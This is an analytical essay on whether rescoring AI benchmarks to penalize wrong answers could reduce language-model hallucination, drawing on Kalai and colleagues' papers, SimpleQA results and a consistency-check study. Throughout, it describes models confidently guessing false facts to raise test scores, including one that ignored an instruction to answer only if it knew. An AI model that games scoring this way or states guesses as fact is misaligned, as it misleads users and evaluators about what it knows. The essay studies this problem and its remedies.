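# Whether changing how AI tests are scored can, by itself, reduce hallucination in language models

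## The claim, and what "scoring alone" could mean

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a language model, the kind of system behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, states as fact. In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three assistants what the acronym PGGB stands for (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026). ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named a closed-end investment fund, and DeepSeek offered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong. Any of the assistants could have said it did not know or asked where the acronym came from.

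An abstention is a reply that declines to answer, and a model may not abstain even when asked to. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

Developers make such models in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. It picks up grammar, spelling and many facts, but also a tendency to complete "was born on" with a date whether or not the text contained the right one. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers show the model good replies, collect people's judgements of which of two replies is better, and apply reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a higher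 numerical reward. They often also aim to reduce hallucination at this stage, and several post-training techniques do reduce it.

Developers test models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Leaderboards rank models by their scores, and developers publish results from a few benchmarks (the headline benchmarks) to show that a new model beats its rivals. The usual rule, accuracy scoring, gives one point for a correct answer and zero for a wrong answer or an abstention.

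A model is well calibrated when the probabilities it assigns to its answers match how often they are right. Similarly, when a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. Good calibration does not rule out hallucination. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could answer every question wrongly, attach 0% confidence to each answer, and have no calibration error. Whether a model hallucinates depends partly on whether it abstains when its confidence is low.

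### The claim and its changing wording

Three researchers at OpenAI and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech published the preprint with the birthday example on 4 September 2025. They explained hallucination in two steps. Pretraining produces errors because some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern a model could learn. Post-training fails to remove all of these errors because developers judge models by tests on which guessing can raise a score but not lower it.

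Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea. C. K. Chow analysed the trade-off between errors and abstentions in 1970, and exams such as India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT have used negative marking. Kalai and colleagues mainly add the argument that existing AI tests have to include the penalty. Researchers had already built special hallucination tests, and these had not solved the problem. The preprint contrasts hallucination with the overuse of "Certainly" at the start of replies. A developer can fix that habit with one extra test, because dropping the word doesn't lower scores on other benchmarks. Abstaining lowers scores on nearly all of them, so adding one more test leaves the balance of incentives unchanged.

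According to the abstract, the "epidemic" of penalizing uncertain responses "can only be addressed through a socio-technical mitigation", namely new scoring for the benchmarks that dominate leaderboards, which the leaderboards must then adopt. This claim is about the penalty, not hallucination itself, and it is close to a truism, since removing a penalty from the scoring means changing the scoring. But the preprint also calls the abundance of misaligned evaluations "the root problem", so the stronger reading, that hallucination itself can only be addressed this way, has some basis in the text.

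The version that *Nature* published in April 2026 is more guarded. In it, Kalai and colleagues write that further progress "may depend as much on what we measure as on what we ...". They now present measurement as possibly equal in importance to model building, rather than as the only remedy. In the same sentence, they acknowledge that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models. Those rates fell while accuracy scoring was the norm, which is hard to reconcile with "only" in its strong sense.

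OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), an explanation for the public published a day after the preprint, differs from both. It attributes the persistence of hallucination "partly" to evaluations and says that they "do not directly cause" hallucination, yet it confidently announces a "straightforward fix". Vempala was more cautious about the remedy. In *From Socrates to ChatGPT*, a Georgia Tech news story from October 2025, he said that the changes would require "acceptance and support from AI companies and users".

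### Three propositions that are often run together

A good deal of the argument over this work comes from treating three different propositions as one:

1. Accuracy scoring makes guessing the best policy for a test-taker who wants a high score.
2. Accuracy scoring is the main reason why hallucination persists after post-training.
3. New scoring would reduce hallucination.

When a test scores only accuracy, a wrong answer and an abstention both earn zero, so guessing can only raise a model's expected score. OpenAI illustrates this with two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, abstained on 1% of the questions, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. o4-mini scores two points higher on accuracy, although its error rate (the share of all questions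 it answers wrongly) is almost three times as high.

The claim that accuracy scoring is the *main* reason hallucination persists needs much more support. It is a causal claim about how developers have built models, and a real incentive can matter little if something else has a stronger effect in the same direction. A survey of benchmarks can show that the incentive is widespread, but not how much of the remaining hallucination it causes. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) instead argues that theoretical limits and imperfect data guarantee some baseline rate of hallucination, which evaluation practices amplify. It also points to post-training, where the people comparing answers often prefer a confident reply to a hedged one.

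Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the causal claim, which they take to be that hallucination results "primarily" from incentives. They argue that hallucination is a property of the transformer, the neural-network design behind most current language models. On their account, a transformer must always produce some continuation of the text and cannot detect that it lacks grounds for one, so it never really has the option of withholding an answer.

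That last step seems wrong. "I don't know" is itself a continuation, as Ackermann and Emanuilov concede when they describe abstention as just another token sequence that a model can learn, and gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on about half of SimpleQA's questions. A better objection is that a model might abstain on the wrong questions, because its probabilities reflect how common a pattern is in text and not whether a statement is true. But how closely those probabilities correspond to truth is an empirical question that a description of the architecture can't settle. Ackermann and Emanuilov deny that the old scoring caused hallucination, but they accept that new scoring would help when they say that benchmarks "may reduce some hallucinations through behavioral nudges". They prefer an external program that checks each claim against a structured store of facts and forces an abstention when the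 check fails. They offer it as the way to *eliminate* hallucination, which is a higher bar than reducing it.

So the value of new scoring does not depend on what caused hallucination. Rescoring could help even if pretraining and human raters caused most of it. It could also fail even if accuracy scoring was the main cause, for instance if developers kept publishing the old scores.

### How a score can reach a model

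A benchmark score is computed after the model has answered, so it can affect the model's later answers only through some further step. That could happen in three ways.

Scoring can change a model's behavior most quickly through the prompt, the text that the model receives. Kalai and colleagues propose open rubrics, test questions that state how errors and abstentions count. One of their examples gives 1 point for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one, so it instructs the model to abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be correct. (A closed rubric leaves the scoring unstated, as most benchmarks do now.) The model itself doesn't change, so the effect lasts only as long as the instruction is in the prompt. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely specify a confidence threshold, so a model could abstain sensibly under an open rubric and still guess in ordinary conversation.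 The instruction may also fail, as in the birthday example, where DeepSeek-V3 was told to answer only if it knew.

Scores also act through selection, because developers release the candidate models that score well and adopt or drop techniques on the same basis. According to Kalai and colleagues, scores in practice guide the choice of data, architectures and algorithms throughout development. This can happen without giving the model the scoring rule. Suppose SimpleQA's scoring subtracted one point for each wrong answer. On OpenAI's figures, gpt-5-thinking-mini would then score −4 and o4-mini −51, whereas o4-mini is slightly ahead when only accuracy is scored. A developer choosing between them by the new score would release the one that makes about a third as many errors, without either model having changed. However, developers can only select from what they have already built.

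Scoring affects a model most directly through training. If developers use benchmark-style questions for reinforcement learning and reward only correct answers, training strengthens guessing, though a different reward could strengthen abstention. But a public leaderboard's scoring rule affects training this way only if developers copy it into their private reward or train on the benchmark's own questions and scoring.

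*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, September 2026), a position paper, makes a related distinction between the training-time gradient, evaluation-time selection and the deployment-time decision. The training-time gradient is the reward signal that changes the model. Ravikumar's example is GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems used both as a benchmark and as training material. A response without the matching number gets no reward, so the model learns to always produce a number. Evaluation-time selection is the choice among finished models. The deployment-time decision is a company's choice about how its product should behave in use, for example in medicine or law, where a wrong answer may do far more harm than no answer. Ravikumar argues that benchmark reform affects selection, and affects training only where a benchmark doubles as training data. It does not fix deployment decisions, which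 Ravikumar leaves to post-training aimed at honesty. The scheme has no separate category for open rubrics, and arguably doesn't need one, since by themselves they change the conditions of a test but not the model.

### Whether reform is necessary, and whether it is enough

Ravikumar's conclusion is that benchmark reform is "necessary, not sufficient". The "not sufficient" half follows fairly directly from the distinction between selection and deployment. The "necessary" half is harder to establish, and Ravikumar builds it on three findings by other researchers:

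- Yin and colleagues found that reinforcement learning for reasoning makes models more prone to invoke tools they do not have, even when the training material contained only mathematics problems.
- Suleymanov and colleagues found that when a system flags sensitive passages in a model's answer, large models rewrite them constructively while small ones cut the text until it is useless.
- Bastounis and colleagues proved that a system which reasons consistently across paraphrases and always answers must hallucinate infinitely often on certain classes of problem. The only escape is to compute, implicitly, an "I don't know" function.

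Ravikumar interprets all of these as signs of one missing ability, calibrated abstention, and argues that developers will not select for it while the dominant benchmarks give abstentions a score of zero.

An obvious objection, which Ravikumar acknowledges, is that post-training has already made models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google better at abstaining, without benchmarks having to change first. In reply, Ravikumar cites Kirichenko and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning for reasoning degraded abstention by 24% on average over 20 datasets, though that average comes from only two pairs of models. The reply also depends on a conjecture, which Ravikumar labels as one, that post-training teaches models to abstain where they already register uncertainty but not where they are confidently mistaken. Ravikumar names a result that would overturn this position. If post-training without any scoring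 reform brought residual error below 10% on a suitable abstention benchmark, reform would become a complement and no longer a prerequisite. The benchmark would have to isolate questions that a model cannot answer with the means available to it, such as the current time for a model without a clock.

The claim that changing the scoring is necessary to *reduce* hallucination looks too strong. OpenAI released a model that abstained on half of SimpleQA, with only a small loss in accuracy, while accuracy scoring was still the norm. The theorem does not support the claim either, because it requires a function inside the system and does not address leaderboards, and Ravikumar accepts that current models do not strictly belong to the class of systems it covers. A more modest version of the claim still holds. Developers can reduce hallucination even when benchmarks discourage it, but doing so lowers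 their headline scores, which gives them a reason to stop early.

### The sense of "alone" worth testing

Taken literally, a change in scoring alone cannot reduce hallucination. If a leaderboard changes its formula but nobody retrains a model, releases a different one or rewrites a prompt, the ranking changes and users get the same answers as before. That reading is too narrow to be useful, but crediting scoring with every later improvement in honesty, whatever prompted it, would be too broad.

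The sense worth testing lies between these. Suppose the most prominent benchmarks start to penalize errors, and everything else changes only in response. Developers may retrain models, choose different ones to release or adopt techniques they had shelved, as long as they do so because of the new scores. Nobody separately gives raters new instructions, passes a law, adds a fact-checker or persuades users to welcome "I don't know" as an answer. The question is whether models would then state fewer falsehoods as fact in ordinary use, where the prompt contains no scoring rubric.

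A fair judgement of new scoring has to consider both the error rate and coverage, the share of questions that a model answers at all, because a model can avoid errors by declining to answer. Vempala (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a short talk on the preprint, said that post-training could in principle remove hallucination entirely. The preprint describes a system that never hallucinates, made of a database of questions and answers plus a calculator, which replies "I don't know" to everything else, but few people would want it as an assistant. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini's coverage was 51 percentage points lower than o4-mini's. This was a very favourable trade-off, since wrong answers made up 49 of those points and correct answers only 2.

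## How accuracy scoring rewards guessing, and what a penalty changes

### Why abstaining never pays under accuracy scoring

Suppose a model's best answer to a question has probability p of being correct. Accuracy scoring gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention. The expected score is therefore p for answering and 0 for abstaining, so answering is better whenever p is above zero.

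The last step is to show that some answer always has a probability above zero of being correct. In the proof by Kalai and colleagues, the test-taker chooses from a finite list of plausible replies, and at least one reply that is not an abstention would count as correct. The probabilities the test-taker assigns to these answers being correct must therefore add up to at least 1. They can't all be zero, so the most probable answer has a higher expected score than "I don't know". The proof doesn't depend on how much the model knows or how well calibrated it is. It also covers a model with a search engine, because a guess still has a higher expected score than an abstention when the search finds nothing.

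On a test of 1,000 questions about strangers' birthdays, a model with no information about the answers would score nearly three points on average if it always guessed a date, and zero if it always abstained. Guessing would also produce about 997 false statements, but accuracy scoring doesn't penalize them.

The proof applies only to questions that have a correct answer other than an abstention. If a question has no correct answer, guessing and abstaining both score zero. A few benchmarks count "I don't know" as the right answer. For example, BBQ, a test of social bias, describes a Christian and a Muslim running from the scene of a bombing and asks who probably planted the bomb. The description doesn't include enough information to tell, so a model that picks either man loses the point.

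The proof also shows only the direction of the incentive, not its strength, which depends on p. Ravikumar notes that the argument is stronger for multiple-choice tests, where a blind guess among four options earns a quarter of a point on average. For an open question about a stranger's birthday, guessing gains about a quarter of a point per hundred questions, which seems very unlikely to affect anyone's development decisions. In practice, guessing becomes worthwhile when a model has partial knowledge or the test supplies candidate answers.

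### How a penalty becomes a threshold

Now let a wrong answer cost L points, while a correct answer still earns 1 and an abstention 0. The expected score of an answer is

p − L(1 − p).

Answering is better than abstaining when this is greater than zero. Collecting the terms in p gives p(1 + L) > L, so p must be greater than the threshold t = L/(1 + L). When L is 0, t is also 0, as in accuracy scoring. The table shows the expected score of answers that are 60%, 80% and 95% likely to be correct.

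| Error penalty L | Threshold t | Score at p = 0.60 | Score at p = 0.80 | Score at p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.90 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

With a penalty of 1, all three answers are still worth giving. A penalty of 3 makes the 60% answer a bad bet, and at 9 only the 95% answer is worth giving. (The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues pairs a threshold of 0.75 with a penalty of 2. That is a slip, since a penalty of 2 gives a threshold of two thirds.)

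This is essentially Chow's rule from 1970, under which a pattern-recognition system does best to reject an input whenever the probability of the most likely label is below a fixed threshold. The threshold depends on how bad an error is compared with a rejection.

An examiner can get the same effect without negative marks by giving t points for an abstention, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an error. Subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t turns this scheme into the penalty scheme, so the two reward the same choices. Kalai and colleagues use the abstention credit in their experiments because it is easier to follow. If abstaining earns 75% credit, a guess raises the expected score only when it is more than 75% likely to be correct.

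The formula does not specify L. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but they attach no numbers, so any penalty above zero fits the ranking. In 2026 Anthropic reported a net score with L = 1. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), the notes of a lecture that Kalai gave at MIT, criticizes this score on two grounds. The score still rewards a guess that is 51% likely to be right, and it treats all errors alike, although getting an elevator's capacity wrong is worse than inventing the meaning of PGGB. The harm can also depend on how a fact is used. A wrong birthday is usually harmless, but not when a hospital uses it to verify a patient's treatment.

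A penalty changes which answers are worth giving, but it doesn't give a model a better estimate of p, the chance that an answer is right. If a model assigns 90% confidence to answers that are right only half the time, its estimate will favor answering at L = 3, and it will lose a point per question on average. The penalty exposes this overconfidence, but whether it is then corrected depends on the developer.

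### What ten influential benchmarks reward

Kalai and colleagues looked at four leaderboards in mid-2025 to find out how common accuracy scoring is. Two of them, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, combine existing benchmarks. The other two each cover a single benchmark: SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix problems in real software, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions. Together, the four leaderboards yielded ten benchmarks.

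| Benchmark | What it tests | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, multiple choice | None |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge across many subjects, multiple choice | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in dozens of fields | None |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad mathematics | None |
| MATH (level 5) | Competition mathematics | None |
| BBH | A mix of hard reasoning tasks | None |
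| MuSR | Multistep reasoning | None |
| IFEval | Following formatting and length instructions | None |
| SWE-bench | Repairing software | None |
| WildBench | Requests from real users' chats | Partial |

Even WildBench, the one exception, may favour a flawed answer over an abstention. Another language model grades the answers on a ten-point scale. The rubric assigns 3 or 4 to a poor response that doesn't help the user in any meaningful way, and 5 or 6 to a fair response that has some issues, such as factual errors or hallucinations. "I don't know" doesn't help the user solve the problem, so it could easily score 3 or 4, though this is inferred from the rubric's wording and not from measured scores. This ranking isn't obviously a mistake, since someone planning a trip may well prefer a useful plan with one wrong opening time to no plan.

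Using language models as graders adds another incentive to guess. Kalai and his co-authors note that these graders sometimes accept long but incorrect answers, even in mathematics, so a wrong guess can earn a point that a careful human marker would not give.

The survey is convincing about the scoring rule but less convincing about hallucination. Only GPQA, MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam depend heavily on knowing facts. A model that fails an IFEval question has typically used a comma where the instructions forbade commas, which is an error but not a falsehood stated as fact. A broken patch on SWE-bench is closer to hallucination, at least if the model says the patch works. So "nine out of ten" overstates how many of these tests directly reward making up facts. The selection is also small. HELM as a whole contains hundreds of evaluations, and some of them, including BBQ, accept an abstention.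 Kalai and colleagues reasonably reply that few people look beyond the main leaderboard.

These were headline benchmarks in 2025, when Google and OpenAI each published results on several of them. By late 2026 most had gone from the two companies' results tables. The tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of that model, have about 40 rows but include only two of the ten benchmarks: GPQA, in a harder version called Diamond, and Humanity's Last Exam. Google DeepMind lists none of the ten by name in its table for Gemini 4 Carbon, though it includes composite indices that may draw on some of them. Ravikumar's own survey is even more dated. It covers MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K, which don't reward abstaining, but neither company's tables include any of them.

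The newer headline tests mostly measure whether a model can complete a long task, such as operating a computer or repairing a large program. Most still report something like a success rate, on which admitting failure presumably scores no higher than failing. Guessing can therefore still raise a model's score, but it is less closely tied to making false statements about the world. Headline tests probably encourage guessing at obscure facts less now than when the preprint appeared.

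Where the best models score close together near the top of a test, a little lucky guessing can still decide which comes first. GPT-6 Astra scores 96.0% on GPQA Diamond. If we assume, for illustration, that it either knows an answer or picks blindly among four options, its 4% of wrong answers would imply about 1.3 percentage points of lucky correct ones. Abstaining instead of guessing would then lower its score to 94.7%, below the 95.3% that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scores in the same table.

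Models also lose points when they refuse questions on safety grounds, because accuracy scoring counts a refusal as a missing answer, just as it does an admission of ignorance. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 declined 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam because of its protective policies. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the model ranked at or near the top when an older Claude model answered the declined questions in its place, but dropped significantly where testers counted refusals as failures.

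OpenAI also lists an internal hallucination benchmark, on which GPT-6 Astra scores 4.2% and its predecessor 12.2% (lower is better). The benchmark seems to measure false claims about the model's own capabilities, which the announcement discusses separately, rather than false claims about the world. Still, the headline table does include a row on hallucination, though it is one of about 40, which is the imbalance that Kalai and his co-authors complain of.

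### Two OpenAI models on SimpleQA

SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions from the previous section, is not among the ten, and it already separates errors from abstentions. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei and colleagues (2024) grade each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and describe the ideal model as one that gets as many questions right as possible while not attempting those it is unsure of. Developers nevertheless often publish only the share of correct answers. SimpleQA is also deliberately hard. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024), most of its questions had to make GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 hallucinate to be included, so error rates on the test don't show how often models make errors in everyday use.

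For the *Nature* version of their paper, Kalai and colleagues repeated the comparison of OpenAI's two small models. They asked each model the questions in two ways, once without mentioning scoring and once with an instruction to make its best guess because only correct answers count.

| Model and prompt | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, scoring not mentioned | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
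| o4-mini, scoring not mentioned | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

With no mention of scoring, o4-mini leads by 4.6 percentage points on accuracy. To find the penalty at which the ranking flips, set the two penalized scores equal: 16.0 − 20.8L = 20.6 − 76.8L. This gives 56.0L = 4.6, so L is about 0.08. A leaderboard that took off a tenth of a point for each error would put GPT-5-mini first. (On the figures that OpenAI published in 2025, the ranking flips at about 0.04.)

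The corresponding threshold is 7.6%. Compared with GPT-5-mini, o4-mini answered 60.6 percentage points more of the questions, adding 4.6 points of correct answers and 56.0 points of wrong ones. On net, its extra answers were therefore right about 7.6% of the time. Few users would want a model to state such unreliable answers as fact.

When the penalty is raised to L = 1, both models score below zero, so a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would score higher. GPT-5-mini is cautious only compared with o4-mini, since it was wrong more often than right when it did answer.

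The lower half of the table shows how accuracy scoring can misrepresent what a cautious model knows. When both models were encouraged to guess, GPT-5-mini scored higher than o4-mini. But its accuracy rose by only 5.8 points, while its error rate rose by 55.9 points. Most of the answers it added were wrong, so abstaining had usually been the better choice.

OpenAI released GPT-5-mini anyway, which is evidence against the strongest form of the claim, that until the scoring changes, developers would lose too much by releasing models that abstain. A defender of the claim could reply, probably correctly, that SimpleQA isn't one of the benchmarks that matter most, and that abstaining on obscure facts doesn't lower a model's score on a test of mathematics or programming. But if a model can decline to guess at obscure facts without scoring lower on the tests developers care about, then those tests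 are not the reason other models keep guessing at such facts.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of scoring, because the two models differ in age, training and probably much else. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and his co-authors name both capability (the model can't retrieve the fact) and incentive (training rewards it for not abstaining) as contributors to hallucination, but do not separate them empirically. The 2026 study tries to do so by comparing questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. A model is about equally poor at retrieving an answer in both cases, but the honest reply differs.

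### A consistency check on four models

Comparing two finished models leaves open whether a developer who already has a way to reduce hallucination would gain from using it. For this Kalai and colleagues ran a case study in February 2026 with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, with and without a simple technique for catching doubtful answers:

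1. The model answers the question twice, independently.
2. The same model then sees both answers and judges whether they are consistent.
3. If they are, the system returns the first answer. Otherwise it returns "I don't know".

The idea is that a model that has learned a fact will tend to repeat it, while one that is making up a date will tend to give a different one the second time. Kalai and colleagues chose the check because it is simple, not because it is the best available. They used default settings and did not adjust for cost, so the figures are not a fair comparison of the four companies. It is also unclear which version of one model they tested, because the guide to the study's code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy…"*, lists GPT-5.2 where the paper lists GPT-5.

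The study scored the answers under both closed and open rubrics. Each cell below shows the score without the check before the arrow and the score with it after. A score of 1 would mean every answer was correct.

| Model | Closed rubric, L = 0 | Closed rubric, L = 1 | Open rubric, L = 0 | Open rubric, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
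| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column shows ordinary accuracy, which the check lowers for every model. A developer who cared only about accuracy would leave the check out.

Subtracting the second closed-rubric column from the first gives the share of questions each model answered wrongly, because a score at L = 1 is accuracy minus the error rate. The check raises a model's score when L times the number of errors it avoids exceeds the number of correct answers it discards. Each model's break-even penalty is therefore the number of correct answers discarded divided by the number of errors avoided.

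| Model | Error rate without → with the check | Errors avoided (points) | Correct answers lost (points) | Break-even L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28% → 9% | 19 | 10 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5 | 44% → 14% | 30 | 7 | 0.23 |
| Grok 4 | 47% → 15% | 32 | 13 | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% → 20% | 10 | 3 | 0.30 |

The published scores have only two decimal places, so these penalties are approximate, and Claude's could be between about 0.2 and 0.4. Even so, the check clearly cuts errors, by about two thirds for three of the models and by one third for Claude, which had already abstained on about a third of the questions without it. It removes between two and four wrong answers for each correct one lost. The remaining errors are mostly cases where the model gave compatible wrong answers twice, which this check can't catch at any penalty.

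Kalai and his co-authors conclude that accuracy scoring "discourages adoption" of the check and that open rubrics encourage it. But they measured only which system scores higher under each rule. No developer in the study had to decide whether to adopt the check, and a higher score is only one consideration in that decision. The check requires two answers and a judgement instead of one answer, which makes each reply slower and more expensive, and it leaves more users without an answer. Some public leaderboards have since begun to penalize errors, and how developers responded is better evidence of whether scoring affects adoption than test scores are.

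### What stating the penalty adds

All four break-even penalties are well below 1, so if a leaderboard subtracted one point per error, every model would score higher with the check than without it, even if the models weren't told about the penalty. The leaderboard could rescore existing answers instead of running the test again. The researchers produced the study's closed-rubric scores this way, rescoring a single set of answers at each penalty.

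In the published table, the system with the check has the higher net score for all four models, counting +1 for a correct answer and −1 for an error. It does worse only on accuracy. Kalai and colleagues define net score the same way in their lecture notes, but mistakenly say that this system "loses on net score" under closed rubrics, and infer that open rubrics align incentives better. The penalty therefore accounts for most of the change in incentives, and stating it in the prompt needs a different justification.

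One argument for stating the penalty in the prompt is that developers are unlikely to agree on a single value, because, as Kalai and colleagues point out in their preprint, the ideal penalty depends on the application and the users. If the penalty is hidden, a model tuned for cautious users will lose to one that guesses more when the leaderboard sets a low penalty, and beat it when the penalty is high. If the prompt states the penalty, a single model can in principle do best at every value by adjusting to it. Developers also have less reason to call the grading unfair, as students would if they lost marks for wrong answers without being told beforehand.

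Another advantage is that a cautious model's score better reflects its knowledge. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.37 on accuracy when the prompt didn't mention scoring and 0.46 when it asked for a best guess, though its knowledge was the same. It trailed GPT-5 by 12 points on the closed rubric and by 4 on the open one, so much of the gap came from how readily each model guessed. A developer whose model abstains by default would have good reason to want a test with an open rubric.

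The claim that open rubrics favour the check even at L = 0 is weaker than it looks. Abstaining is pointless at that setting, so the researchers replaced the check with a procedure in which the model picks the better of its two answers. The gains of one or two points come from having a second answer to choose from, not from abstaining. The result is useful because it shows that a system can switch between guessing and abstaining according to the rubric without losing accuracy, but the researchers made the switch themselves by changing the procedure.

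At L = 1, stating the rule narrows the advantage of the check for three of the four models. It falls from 0.23 to 0.12 for GPT-5, from 0.19 to 0.04 for Grok 4 and from 0.07 to 0.03 for Claude, while Gemini's stays at 0.09. This is probably because the models abstain more when told that errors lose points, which leaves fewer errors for the check to catch. (The section on stated penalties covers how closely they follow the stated threshold.) A hidden penalty of 1 therefore gives developers at least as strong a reason to adopt the check as a stated one.

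Closed rubrics, which hide the penalty, and open rubrics, which state it, also measure different abilities, so they can rank models differently. Without the check, Claude comes second of the four under a hidden penalty of 1 and last under a stated one, even though its score doubles from 0.07 to 0.14. It was relatively cautious by default, and the other models caught up when the prompt gave them a reason to be cautious. Leaderboard designers have to choose whether to rank models on how sensibly they abstain unprompted or on how well they adjust to a stated rule. Users rarely state a threshold, so the hidden penalty is closer to what they will experience. Kalai and colleagues add that, with suitable scores for each context, closed-rubric tests could measure whether a model can judge for itself how serious an error would be.

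## Errors that begin in pretraining, and how many of them abstaining can remove

Penalizing errors rewards a model for withholding answers that are probably wrong. How much this can reduce hallucination depends on why the model produces wrong answers and whether it has low confidence in them. Kalai and colleagues trace a large class of errors to pretraining. Their argument does not involve benchmarks, and it would hold even if every sentence in the training data were true.

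### From writing a text to judging one

The argument links writing valid texts to judging whether a given text is valid. A model that reliably writes valid texts must give them higher probabilities than it gives to errors, so anyone could use those probabilities to tell the two apart. Writing valid texts reliably must therefore be hard wherever judging them is hard.

To make this precise, Kalai and colleagues imagine a test in which half of the items are valid texts from the training data and half are random plausible errors. A valid item might be "Mia Holdner's birthday is 4/1", and an error "Colin Merivale's birthday is 8/29". Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible errors, with |V| and |E| texts in them. The language model takes the test through its probabilities: a text counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and as an error otherwise. Theorem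 1 in the *Nature* version states that, for any language model,

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

- err is the probability that a text the model generates is an error.
- err_iiv (for "is it valid") is the share of test items that the model misjudges.
- |V|/|E| compares the number of valid texts with the number of plausible errors. For a birthday, the valid replies are the right date and "I don't know", against 364 wrong dates, so the ratio is about 0.005.
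- δ measures one kind of miscalibration. Take all the texts to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|. δ is the gap between how often such texts occur in the model's output and how often they occur in the training data.

The factor of 2 comes from comparing how much each mistake adds to the two error rates. When the model misclassifies an error as valid, it has given that text a probability above 1/|E|. The text makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so the mistake adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. When the model misclassifies valid texts as errors, it has given them low probabilities. If δ is small, low-probability texts are about as common in the model's output as in the training data. Only a few of those in the output can be valid, because there are just |V| valid texts and each low-probability one has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest must be errors.

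Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If a model produced its high-probability texts too often or too rarely, multiplying all their probabilities by one constant and rescaling would improve its predictions, and training searches for such improvements. The theorem needs δ to account for models such as one that replies "I don't know" to everything. That model never errs, but its output looks nothing like the training data, so δ is close to 1 and the bound drops to about zero.

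The bound is also close to zero for spelling, but here the reason is that a model easily learns that "Greetings" is valid and "Greatings" is not, so err_iiv is tiny. For the birthday of someone who doesn't appear in the training data, the model can only guess whether a given date is right. err_iiv is then about one half and the bound is close to 1, as expected, since a random date is wrong 364 times in 365.

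### Birthdays that appear only once

No training set covers every fact. Kalai and colleagues estimate how much is missing with a method from Alan Turing, which uses the share of observations that have occurred exactly once to estimate the chance that the next one will be new. If 20 of a birdwatcher's last 100 sightings were of species seen only once, the next bird has about a 20% chance of belonging to a new species.

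The singleton rate is the number of questions that appear exactly once with an answer in the training data, divided by the number of training examples. Suppose a corpus contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays. Of these, 80 million concern people whose birthdays appear repeatedly, such as Einstein, and 20 million concern people whose birthdays appear once, perhaps in an obituary. The singleton rate is 20%, so about 20% of further birthday statements from the same sources would concern people whose birthdays were not in the corpus. The model can only guess these dates, and it will nearly always be wrong.

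The model may have memorised all 20 million one-off birthdays perfectly. They matter because they indicate how many others are missing.

Theorem 3 turns this into a bound, extending earlier work by Kalai and Vempala that had left out prompts and abstentions. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where sr is the singleton rate. In the example, this comes to 0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015 − δ, or about 0.18 − δ. So a calibrated model would get at least 18% of its birthday replies wrong. (With only 1,000 statements, the third term would be larger than 2 and the bound would be useless.) The bound is also nearly as high as it could be. In the supplement to the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues describe a simple calibrated model that memorises every answer in the data and picks at random for everyone else. Its error rate in the example would be at most about 20.1%.

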